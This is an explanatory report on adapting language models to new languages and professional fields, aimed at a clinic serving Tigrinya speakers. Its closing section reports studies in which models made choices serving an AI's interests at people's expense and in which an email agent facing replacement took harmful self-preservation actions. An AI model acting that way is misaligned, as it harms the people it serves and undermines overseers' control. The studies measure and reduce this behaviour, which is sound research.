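None of the model versions in the larger Basque study received new safety training. To test how much of the effect of Meta's safety training remained, Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 prompts about self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. Some were harmful and others only looked harmful. Every violation rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse, is a multiple of 4%, which implies 25 harmful prompts. The adapted models in this test had trained on Basque text and English instructions.

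| Model | Violations in Basque | Violations in English | Bias test in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unadapted | 8% (2 of 25) | 4% (1) | 71.0% |
| 8B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 24% (6) | 16% (4) | 70.8% |
| 8B, adapted from the base model | 44% (11) | 20% (5) | 51.7% |
| 70B, unadapted | 20% (5) | 8% (2) | 84.9% |
| 70B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 4% (1) | 4% (1) | 85.3% |

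The unadapted 8B model had the lowest violation rate of the small models in Basque, at 8%. The team attributes this to poor comprehension, since the model often gave muddled replies that happened to be harmless. Poor comprehension also keeps a model from following legitimate requests, such as a patient's question. Once the model learned Basque, it could answer both these and requests for help with a crime. A low violation rate in a language the model barely understands is therefore weak evidence about its safety training.

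Comprehension can't explain the rise in English from 4% to 16%, because the model already understood English. But that rise is only three prompts, and if the two sets of answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The fall from 20% to 4% in the 70B model's Basque answers is also weak evidence. The clearest difference in the table is between 2 and 11 violations in Basque, but it compares a model that barely understood the language with one that had never had Meta's safety training.

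The bias test is larger and gives a steadier result. Its questions invite a stereotyped answer, and the score is how often the model answers correctly. Adaptation hardly changed the score of either instruction-tuned model, while the version built on the base model did far worse. This result and the violation rates both favour starting from a model with safety training, though other evidence is needed on how far that training carries over to smaller languages. All the models accepted nearly every harmless prompt, so the lower violation rates didn't come from refusing everything.

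### Local knowledge in Japanese

Japanese has far more text than Basque, and several companies have published models adapted to Japanese. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) re-tested four of them against their starting models, both on mathematics and general exams translated from English and on questions about Japan. The table shows scores before and after adaptation.

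| Adapted model | Starting model | Mathematics in Japanese | General exam in Japanese | Questions about Japan (NIILC) | Japanese quiz (JAQKET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.2 → 60.0 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 30.7 → 58.3 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
| Bakeneko | Qwen2.5 32B base | 82.4 → 84.0 | 51.0 → 64.9 | 35.4 → 32.3 | 48.4 → 51.2 |
| ABEJA | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 76.0 → 32.8 | 61.2 → 58.1 | 26.8 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
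| ELYZA | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 76.0 → 69.2 | 61.2 → 62.9 | 26.8 → 36.2 | 49.9 → 61.7 |

Three of the four models gained a lot of knowledge about Japan. Their general ability changed less predictably, and ABEJA's score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell by more than half. Its score on the same problems in English rose from 87.2 to 90.8, so it could evidently still do mathematics. It may have lost the ability to work in Japanese, or it may have written its answers in a form that the scoring program missed. Bakeneko's rise on the general exam is also hard to interpret, because it compares a base model with one that had also been instruction-tuned.

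Takase and Honda then examined how much training the improvement required. They measured training as the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and estimated how much of it was in Japanese from the languages each model produced when it wrote freely. Each doubling of the training in Japanese added roughly the same number of points to scores on the questions about Japan. Adapted models followed about the same trend as models that had trained on a lot of Japanese from the start. The fit is loose, explaining 57% of the variation in scores across models that different companies built in different ways.

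They conclude from this that continual pre-training has no cost advantage over building a model from scratch. That may be true for someone paying for all the training, but it's misleading for a clinic that starts with an open model. The developer has already paid for the model's reasoning and general knowledge, so the clinic pays only to add a language. The finding is still useful, because it suggests that a model can only gain local knowledge by training on local text.

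### The Slovene recipe

The Slovene developers started from the base version of Gemma 3. Starting from a base version did worse in the Basque comparison, but the Slovene developers had far more text. They did the instruction tuning in two stages, first on about 108,000 general examples and then on 88,000 conversations. They left out preference optimisation because they had no Slovene preference data.

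Vreš and colleagues compared the resulting model, GaMS3, with Google's own instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. GaMS3 did better on most of the Slovene tests, including a set of hard science questions (52.7% against 45.1%), but worse on school mathematics (68.9% against 74.3%). When asked to translate English into Slovene, it answered in the wrong language 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Gemma. In the Slovene arena, GaMS3 had a win rate of just over 60% and Gemma had 42.6%, but those figures come from only 95 and 168 votes.

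The project changed the text, the instructions and the order of training together, so these results can't show how much each contributed. Two earlier Slovene models, each with 9 billion parameters, give some evidence about the instructions. They differed only in their instruction data, but one ranked near the bottom of the arena and the other won 64.2% of its comparisons. The better one also did slightly better than GaMS3, despite training on about a tenth as much text. The developers think this is because GaMS3's Slovene sounds more like a machine translation. Translated instructions had seemed harmless in the Basque study, but that study tested them against English instructions and had no good native examples for comparison.

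Safety is a bigger gap in the Slovene work. The developers started from the base model, so they lost the safety training in Google's finished version and replaced it with 459 human-written prompts. They evaluated GaMS3 only on knowledge, translation and user preference, so their results don't show whether 459 prompts were enough. This is worth checking because the Basque model that started from a base model had a 44% violation rate.

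### Whether stronger models still need adapting

All these projects started from models that were weak in the language. Newer multilingual models are better, which could make adaptation unnecessary.

For dialects of well-supported languages, that may already have happened. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French and tested whether they understood regional expressions. With the best mixture of text, the weakest model's score rose from 27.5 to 35.7, while the two strongest lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. They used very little text and the same LoRA settings throughout, so larger updates might have helped the strong models too.

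The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Doubling the training text to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points for the weakest model, but removing Québec literature from the mixture erased nearly all the gain from training. Training only on forums, social media and speech lowered the scores of eight of the nine models, even though that text is closer to how people talk. Khan and colleagues suggest that older novels contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. A test of current slang might have favoured the forums. For the clinic, this is a reason to include the kind of Tigrinya that patients use, along with formal health leaflets, and to test on both.

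Basque is a different case. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained newer base models on Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, using about 3.5 billion tokens for each language. The scores are averages on tests in the training language, before and after training.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 47.4 → 60.6 | 51.0 → 67.6 | 55.6 → 70.8 |
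| Galician | 58.9 → 59.6 | 61.8 → 62.6 | 63.4 → 66.1 |
| Catalan | 59.1 → 60.9 | 62.8 → 64.6 | 66.6 → 68.1 |
| Spanish | 66.4 → 65.9 | 68.6 → 67.1 | 71.0 → 70.5 |

Qwen3 8B was better at Basque than Llama before training on the text, and it still improved more. The models improved little in Galician and Catalan, probably because both languages are close to Spanish, which the models already handled well. Basque has no known related language that could help in the same way. Tigrinya is related to Amharic, but models are trained on much less Amharic than Spanish, so the clinic's situation is probably closer to the Basque one.

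The newer models have caught up on some skills but not others. On a test of following exact instructions in Basque, such as including a given keyword, the unadapted Qwen3 8B scored 54.1% and the adapted Llama from Sainz and colleagues' project scored 46.8%. The adapted Llama did better on the Basque knowledge and comprehension tests, scoring 61.8% to Qwen's 44.1%, and on translation into Basque, with a BLEU score of 15.0 to Qwen's 3.5. A newer model may therefore follow a patient's instructions but still get the language or the local facts wrong.

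Repeating the adaptation for each new release is a burden for a small community. Valero and colleagues tried to reduce this work by merging, which combines the weights of two versions of a model. They trained the base model on Basque once and merged it with the developer's instruction-tuned version, using no Basque instructions. For Qwen3 14B, this raised the Basque test average from 52.1% to 63.3% and lowered the instruction-following score only from 62.8% to 61.4%. For the 8B model, the same kind of merge lowered the instruction-following score by more than 10 points. Other ways of merging avoided that loss but scored about the same or slightly worse on the Basque tests. No method was best for every model and language.

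A larger model can also make up for a lack of adaptation, up to a point. The unadapted Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.6% on Sainz and colleagues' Basque tests, more than any of their adapted 8B models. The unadapted Gemma 3 27B won 66.1% of its comparisons in the Slovene arena, slightly more than the smaller GaMS3. But the unadapted Llama 3.1 70B got only 53.5% of questions about Basque culture right, while the best small models got about 66%. In Takase and Honda's tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of Japanese from the start scored 52.0 on the NIILC questions about Japan, almost twice as much as the unadapted Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Adapting Llama 3.1 70B to Basque raised its average to 76.5% and its score on Basque culture to 77.7%, ahead of GPT-4o's 74.8%.

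These comparisons mostly involve open models from 2024 and 2025, and the need for adaptation has probably shrunk since. The Basque researchers at HiTZ still see enough use for it to have made *Latxa-Qwen3.5-4B*, a Basque version of a newer and much smaller model. But in 2025 a commercial model, GPT-4o, already had the highest rating in the Basque arena, 47 points above the adapted 70B model. A clinic that can legally send patients' questions to an outside company should therefore try the best commercial models in Tigrinya first. If the questions have to stay on its own computers, it will probably choose among smaller open models, which adaptation has helped most.

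## The methods compared in medicine, law and other professions

General models have trained on very little Basque but probably on many medical papers, statutes and finance textbooks, at least in English, so more text of the same kind may teach them little. Professional work also depends on procedure, such as the order in which a nurse asks questions, and a model may not learn that from raw text.

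### Medical models against their own starting points

By 2024, several groups had trained open models such as Llama and Mistral on biomedical articles and reported better scores on medical exams. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten of these models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the exact models from which they were trained. They argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair. Some developers had compared a medical model with a general model of a different size or design. Others had used the same prompt for every model, although a prompt that suits one model can lower another's score.

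The team therefore chose the best prompt format and sample questions for each model separately. It counted a win only when the difference was too large to attribute to chance. With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons on questions about clinical notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%.

The ten models' results varied widely. In an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), OpenBioLLM-70B won 30.8% of its comparisons and lost none, while BioMedGPT-LM-7B did significantly worse than its starting model in 92.3%. The earlier version also found that using a single fixed prompt and not accounting for chance could make medical training look more useful than it was.

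Medical training might help only once a hospital fine-tunes the model for its own task. Jeong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the same questions. The medical models then did better on questions of medical knowledge, but only by 1.6 points on average, and they showed no significant advantage on clinical notes. Many of them had trained on journal articles, which look very different from a doctor's hurried, abbreviated notes. The clinic would probably have the same problem if it trained a model on medical papers and then asked it about messages from patients.

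A better objection is that the ten models were adapted in different ways, some by training on plain articles and others on exam questions, flashcards or chat conversations. The study therefore shows that medical adaptation as practised at the time often failed, but not that continual pre-training can't work. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for example, started from a chat model, and training on plain articles may have damaged it. But Meditron-7B started from a base model and still did significantly worse in 76.9% of its comparisons, so such damage can't be the whole explanation.

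Later work got better results by changing the training method. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found that performance tends to drop early in training before it recovers, which they attribute to instability in the model's general abilities. Training several times on selected, more relevant text raised OpenLlama-3B's average on medical tasks from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. OpenLlama-3B was small and fairly weak, so it had plenty left to learn. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, *ADEPT* reported no gain from ordinary medical training and a gain of two to three points from its more careful version. The sceptics therefore seem to be right about ordinary training on English medical text, and the gains from better training have been modest.

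### Sounding like a doctor before knowing more

Medical text in other languages is rarer, so a model should gain more from training on it. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in German, in a paper with the same main title as the Québec French study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They took eight instruction-tuned models from two generations of the Qwen family, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 copies of each model during training and merged each copy with the original model to preserve its ability to answer requests.

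The team then tested each merged copy in two ways. Multiple-choice exams, translated into German, measured factual knowledge. For the other test, the model answered 216 medical requests, and GPT-5-mini chose between its answers and the original model's. To compare the pace of improvement, the team fitted a curve to each set of scores:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀) · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score settles, and τ determines how quickly it gets there. The curve reaches 90% of its total gain at x = τ · ln 10, or about 2.3τ. If τ is 0.75 billion tokens, that point comes at about 1.7 billion.

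| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Preference over the original model's answers | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in the tokens the model uses | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Accuracy on medical exams | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

The second measure compares how often each token appears in the answers before and after training, so it doesn't depend on a judge. It suggests that the model's vocabulary settled at about the same time as the judge's preferences. When GPT-5-mini rated qualities of the answers separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising to the end, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A model can therefore pick up the style of a German doctor before it has learned what the text can teach it. The difference is one of degree, since exam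 scores improving at the median pace would have made about two thirds of their gain by 1.7 billion tokens.

The difference in pace is less certain than the medians suggest. Only six models had usable curves for both measures, and in five of them preferences settled first. If the two measures improved at the same pace, chance would produce a pattern at least this consistent about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). All 18 copies also came from one run in which the learning rate fell towards the end, so a run planned to stop at 2 billion tokens might produce a more knowledgeable model than the copy saved at that point.

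The third test, which is the closest to a real consultation, gave more discouraging results. The team used 180 health conversations from HealthBench, mostly machine-translated into German, with rubrics written by doctors. After training on 9.5 billion tokens of medical text, only two of the eight models scored higher than before: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and the smallest Qwen3. Those two also had the clearest gains on the exams, which suggests that the rubric scores depend more on medical content than on style. The scores are low and noisy, and the team did no further instruction tuning, which might have helped.

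Doll and colleagues warn against deciding that a model is ready from preference scores alone. Reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge would have the same problem, because the judge could reward medical phrasing long before the facts improved. No doctors judged the answers in this study, and patients might react differently from GPT-5-mini. But a patient is probably less able than GPT-5-mini to notice a wrong dose in a fluent reply, which is another reason to have nurses check the facts.

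The study gives one practical reason to adapt a small model. Adaptation raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's preference score against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean the judge had no preference. A clinic whose computers can't run the larger model would lose less by using the smaller one if it were adapted, at least in how its answers read.

### Law in Taiwan

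Law should be a good case for continual pre-training, because it differs between countries and a model trained mostly on English will have seen little Taiwanese law. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) started from TAIDE, a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been trained on 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They trained it on about 56 billion tokens of Taiwanese laws and court documents and 41 billion of German law, which influenced Taiwan's. Another 10 billion came from sources such as Buddhist texts in Classical Chinese, which resembles the language of Taiwanese law. They then applied instruction tuning on general and legal examples, followed by preference optimisation.

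For comparison, the team took two general instruction-tuned models and trained them on legal examples with LoRA, without continual pre-training on legal text. The tests consisted of four-option bar exam questions, harder questions from a law journal, and issues that judges had debated at a High Court symposium, for which the model had to give the final conclusion. Some models also answered 40 essay questions on criminal law, and GPT-4o graded their responses against reference answers.

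| Starting model | Added training | Bar exam | Journal | Symposium | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE 8B | None | 24.9 | 33.5 | 51.4 | 77.6 |
| TAIDE 8B | Legal text, then examples | 28.6 | 33.5 | 53.1 | not tested |
| TAIDE 8B | The same, then DPO | 24.5 | 28.5 | 43.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 38.8 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Legal examples | 36.6 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
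| Mistral Nemo Instruct | None | 27.2 | 31.0 | 51.3 | 74.3 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | Legal examples | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 62.0 |

After training on the legal text and examples, TAIDE did slightly better on the bar exam and the symposium and the same on the journal questions. It answered 24 more of the 662 exam questions correctly, but its final score was still close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral Nemo gained the most on the exam, more than 10 points, with no added legal text. The same examples made Llama worse on both sets of multiple-choice questions. The team suspects that the examples disrupted the test-taking skills Llama had gained from Meta's thorough post-training.

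Despite its title, the study can't show how much the legal text helped or hurt, because it didn't include a version of TAIDE trained only on the examples. The evidence that continual pre-training can weaken a model on prompted tasks comes mainly from earlier work. Cheng, Huang and Wei found in 2023 that training on domain text gave a model knowledge that was useful after fine-tuning, but made it worse at answering questions directly from a prompt. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023), Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad adapted a model to finance. The adapted model did better on three tasks but worse at judging sentiment.

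The reason may be that the training damaged in-context learning, as it did when models trained on Basque text without any English. The team's legal corpus contained little general text, and the Taiwanese tests each included one solved example, so the models may well have learned more law than the tests measured. The effect of the order of the instruction data also suggests this. The model scored about three points higher on both sets of multiple-choice questions when the team mixed general and legal examples than when the general examples came first.

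Preference optimisation did the most harm to the TAIDE models. DPO cut the symposium score by 9 points, and a related method, ORPO, cut it by 7. Each training pair used the reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. If the model's answer was right but worded differently, the pair would teach the model to avoid it. No lawyer had judged which answer was better, so the result is weak evidence of how preference optimisation would perform with expert judgements.

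Training on legal examples made Mistral Nemo better at multiple-choice questions but worse at writing out the reasoning in essays, where its score fell by 12 points. A law firm that tested the model only on multiple-choice questions would have missed this decline.

### Sorting errors by the training they need

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) tries to work out in advance which failures each method should fix. The field is operations research, where a model turns a written problem, such as scheduling nurses, into equations and then into a program for an optimisation solver. The team started from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model, and sorted its errors before any training. They then checked which errors remained when the prompt included five solved examples. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

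| Kind of error | Errors without examples | Errors with five examples | Stage meant to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format, code and data handling | 199 | 59 | Instruction tuning |
| Wrong mathematical structure | 177 | 108 | Mainly text |
| Whole numbers treated as fractions | 86 | 64 | Mainly text |
| Ratios and nonlinear formulas | 77 | 76 | Mainly text |
| Complex constraints or objectives | 60 | 62 | Mainly text |

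If five examples remove an error, the model must already have had most of the skill, and instruction tuning can teach it to use that skill consistently. This applies to formatting errors, such as when the model wrapped its program in formatting marks that made the program crash. Errors that remain after the examples suggest that the model lacks knowledge. In a staffing problem, the model allowed fractions of a worker and so reported a total of 28,125 instead of 28,250. Neither examples nor repeated attempts corrected this error.

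To test the idea, the team tuned two versions of the model on the same 10,000 examples with the same settings. One had first been trained on a mixture that was about three quarters operations research, with the rest from mathematics, code and general English. The scores are for a single attempt without examples in the prompt.

| Training | NL4OPT (written problems) | OptiBench (written problems) | Working programs | Correct structure |
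|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 63.3% | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 86.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 48.7% |
| Text, then instruction tuning | 89.5% | 67.1% | 71.2% | 59.4% |

The text helped on every test, and most with mathematical structure, as the team had predicted. This is one of the few comparisons that holds the instruction tuning constant, and it favours continual pre-training. But instruction tuning alone raised the structure score by 14.5 points, more than the 10.7 that the text added, although the team had diagnosed structural errors as needing text. The effect of improving the team's examples matched its predictions better. Errors in the choice of objective or model on OptiBench fell from 154 to 128, while errors with nonlinear formulas or the solver's rules rose from 49 to 56.

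Much of the added text consisted of generated problems with worked formulations and programs, which the team had checked with a solver, rather than ordinary raw text. The model therefore got a lot of extra practice in the procedure along with any new knowledge. The text collection also drew on OptiBench, which could inflate the gain on that test.

A good prompt can evidently replace much of this training. With five examples in the prompt, the untrained model got the structure right 71.6% of the time, more than the fully trained model did without examples. With the same examples, the two trained versions scored 83.0% and 84.5%, so the advantage from the text shrank to 1.5 points. On working programs, the untrained model with examples scored 78.2%, higher than both trained versions.

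More instruction data didn't always help either. The team generated its examples with the model itself, and increasing their number from 10,000 to 50,000 lowered the OptiBench score from 62.7% to 58.7%. Correcting errors in the original 10,000 and adding a short checklist to the reasoning raised the NL4OPT score from 81.7% to 86.9%. The clinic's nurses would probably get better results by correcting three hundred answers than by generating thousands more.

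The benefit of the text was much smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a related model with 1.6 trillion parameters. With four attempts per problem, instruction tuning raised its average from 70.2% to 76.7%, and adding the text raised it only to 77.3%. On the smaller model, the text added almost 7 points under the same conditions. This fits the idea that a stronger model has less to learn from the same text, but the evidence is weaker because the team didn't test the text stage separately on the larger model.

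### Reinforcement learning in finance

None of the studies above includes reinforcement learning, but Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) compared it with several kinds of instruction tuning in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*. They collected financial questions with reasoning and answers from larger models, and tested the trained models on FINESSE-Bench, which covers exam questions for financial analysts, technical analysis and derivatives trading.

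They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and a program marks each answer. The training signal for answer i depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model shifts towards the reasoning that led to the right answer. If all four are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing, so the choice of questions matters. The team trained a small classifier to find questions with checkable answers, because a crude reward on open questions could favour neat formatting over correct analysis.

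| Training | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | −3.2 to −4.0 |
| Instruction tuning with self-distillation | +1.0 to +2.8 |
| Merging a tuned model with the original | +0.9 |
| GRPO on hard questions, after self-distillation | a further +0.4 |
| GRPO directly on checkable questions | +3.0 |

Ordinary instruction tuning made the models worse at finance, even though the team had filtered the training examples heavily. Self-distillation, which the team adopted from Kaplan and colleagues' work on forgotten facts, made them better instead. GRPO without instruction tuning did about as well as the best self-distilled model. GRPO may do less damage because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating another model's.

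The gains are small, and the team reports selected comparisons, so the ranking of the two best methods is uncertain. The results do clearly show that the same kind of examples can help or harm, depending on how the developer trains on them. The team did not test continual pre-training. In *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, Ke, Ming and colleagues describe a recipe that includes it. They train on financial text and instructions together, then on preference data.

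### What predicts success

The best predictor of whether training on domain text will help is how much of that text the model has already seen. English medical articles improved recent models only a little, as did Spanish text in the experiments with newer base models, while Basque text improved those models a great deal. Developers seldom publish their training data, so the clinic can't check what a model has seen. It can instead test the model with a few hundred factual questions in Tigrinya about local medicines and national guidelines.

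Training on text that general models have rarely seen can help, but it does not always do so. Few general models are likely to have seen much Taiwanese law, yet TAIDE, which was adapted with more than 100 billion tokens of extra text, scored 10 points below an unadapted Llama 3 8B Instruct on the bar exam. Model size does not reliably predict the gain either. Extra text helped the largest DeepSeek model least, but Doll and colleagues cite a study of Portuguese law, medicine and accounting in which specialised models' advantage grew with size, up to 14 billion parameters.

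The choice of method also depends on whether the task needs facts or a procedure. Training on text suits teaching facts, while teaching a procedure, such as asking a child's age before giving advice, takes worked examples or a reward that a program can check. Many professional tasks need both, and the operations research results show that text full of worked solutions can teach some facts and some procedure.

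Before paying for any training, the clinic can use the Shenzhen team's method to find out what the model lacks. It could take a hundred questions that the model answers badly and ask each one again, first with the relevant page of the treatment guide in the prompt and then with a few good sample answers. If the page fixes the answer, the model lacked a fact, and retrieval may be enough. If the samples fix it, training on a few hundred examples from the nurses could make the behaviour permanent. If neither helps, the model may be too weak in Tigrinya, and the clinic probably needs a better starting model or much more text in the language.

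## Which training stage sets a model's values and manner

A patient with diabetes asks the clinic's model whether she should keep a religious fast. It could urge her not to, explain how to fast more safely, or tell her to ask a doctor. Each reply can be medically accurate, so the choice between them reflects values as well as knowledge. Most of the evidence suggests that those values come from instruction tuning rather than preference optimisation, even though preference optimisation is the stage that uses people's judgements. Documents from an earlier stage and the right preference pairs can also matter a great deal.

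### Opinions that come with the example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's opinions throughout post-training. They started from the 8,100 prompts in PRISM, the collection of conversations with people from many countries, and rewrote them as questions where necessary. They kept questions that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, and dropped factual ones, such as the current rate of immigration. The final test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics.

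The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its verdicts in 92% of a sample of 100. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these probabilities over all the questions and answers:

v(T) = average of [P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)]

The team recorded how much each probability changed during a training stage, and what fraction of the stage passed before the probability neared its highest or lowest value.

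In one study, researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat (real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots) and Alpaca (generated tasks). With WildChat, the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

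Nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. But when the team classified the examples related to its topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, so the models picked up the general stance of their examples. Their stance is partly a matter of manner, since a model that has learned to answer every awkward question with "there are many views" will count as neutral on all 11 topics, whether or not it has learned anything about immigration.

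The clinic's model could therefore learn a position on fasting or traditional remedies from the nurses' three hundred answers, even if only a few of those answers mention either. If the nurses usually end with "ask your doctor", the model will probably do so too, even when the patient has no doctor.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in a much larger model. Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from pre-training and instruction tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Its researchers had expected otherwise, and they limit the claim to Gemini. In follow-up work, Google DeepMind tried to remove unwanted traits, such as negative emotion and confusion about the date, by filtering out the examples that showed them, and found that this often worked surprisingly poorly.

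### Preference pairs with the same opinion on both sides

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their instruction-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model and largely stops adjusting once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had moved the answers on immigration. The team's conclusion that preference optimisation causes little or no change in values is therefore a bit too strong.

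The team attributes the small changes to a narrow "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take the same position. They differ in length, tone or style, so the model learns which style people prefer but almost nothing about which position they prefer.

To test this, the team widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the data and always the rejected one in the other. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer on immigration. Its second row is for the version in which the supporting answers were chosen.

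| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Pairs with opposite positions | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

When the preference pairs instead favoured opposition, which the instruction-tuned model had rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. This fits the earlier point that preference methods reweight answers the model already gives.

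PPO and SimPO, however, shifted the model's values no further with the wide gap than with ordinary data. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of results may start from different instruction-tuned versions, but it suggests that a clear difference between the answers isn't enough alone. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

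If the clinic wants its patients' choices to affect the model's values, it should have them choose between replies that differ in values. One reply might tell the woman with diabetes not to fast, and another might help her plan meals and tablets around the fast. If both replies gave the same warning and one was just more polite, the choice would teach the model only politeness.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's conduct more widely when the reward targets conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that OpenAI used realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of tests of conduct, including some in fields the training scenarios did not cover, and the gains persisted when users tried to undermine them. The weak effect of ordinary preference data therefore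 seems to come largely from what the data contains and how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Describing good conduct in documents

Example answers show a model what to do in particular cases. Alignment midtraining tries to supply the reasons first. Before instruction tuning, developers use ordinary next-token prediction to train the model on documents that describe the desired values or conduct, such as articles, reports, lectures or stories. The clinic could write or generate documents about how good nurses advise patients who fast.

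Pre-training text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model might learn from these how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added about 1% of generated documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice, behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

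The test described such situations and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's interests at people's expense. The generated documents covered the situations in the table's first column but not those in the second.

| Pre-training text | Bad choices, situations covered by documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
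| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. When the prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, while the model given good examples made it 9% of the time. The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one, and the team can't fully explain why.

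Continual pre-training on 1 billion tokens, half of them generated documents and half replay, needed the least training and matters most to anyone adapting an existing model. After post-training, this version made bad choices 15.2% of the time without the special prompt, compared with 13.2% for the version that used the documents throughout pre-training. Using the documents lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points on average. But the questions had only two possible answers, and the team trained each version only once. The post-training safety examples also mostly concerned other risks, so stronger post-training might have closed the gap.

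Training on documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

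The next experiment tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. Training on documents that explain why a model shouldn't act out of self-preservation, and then on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rates as much. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, left them at 48% and 14%.

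The content of the documents also mattered. Models trained on documents that only stated the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20%, compared with 12% when the documents split the rules into more detailed ones and 2% when they explained the reasons for the rules. A clinic's documents should therefore explain why a nurse asks about fasting before setting the time of a dose.

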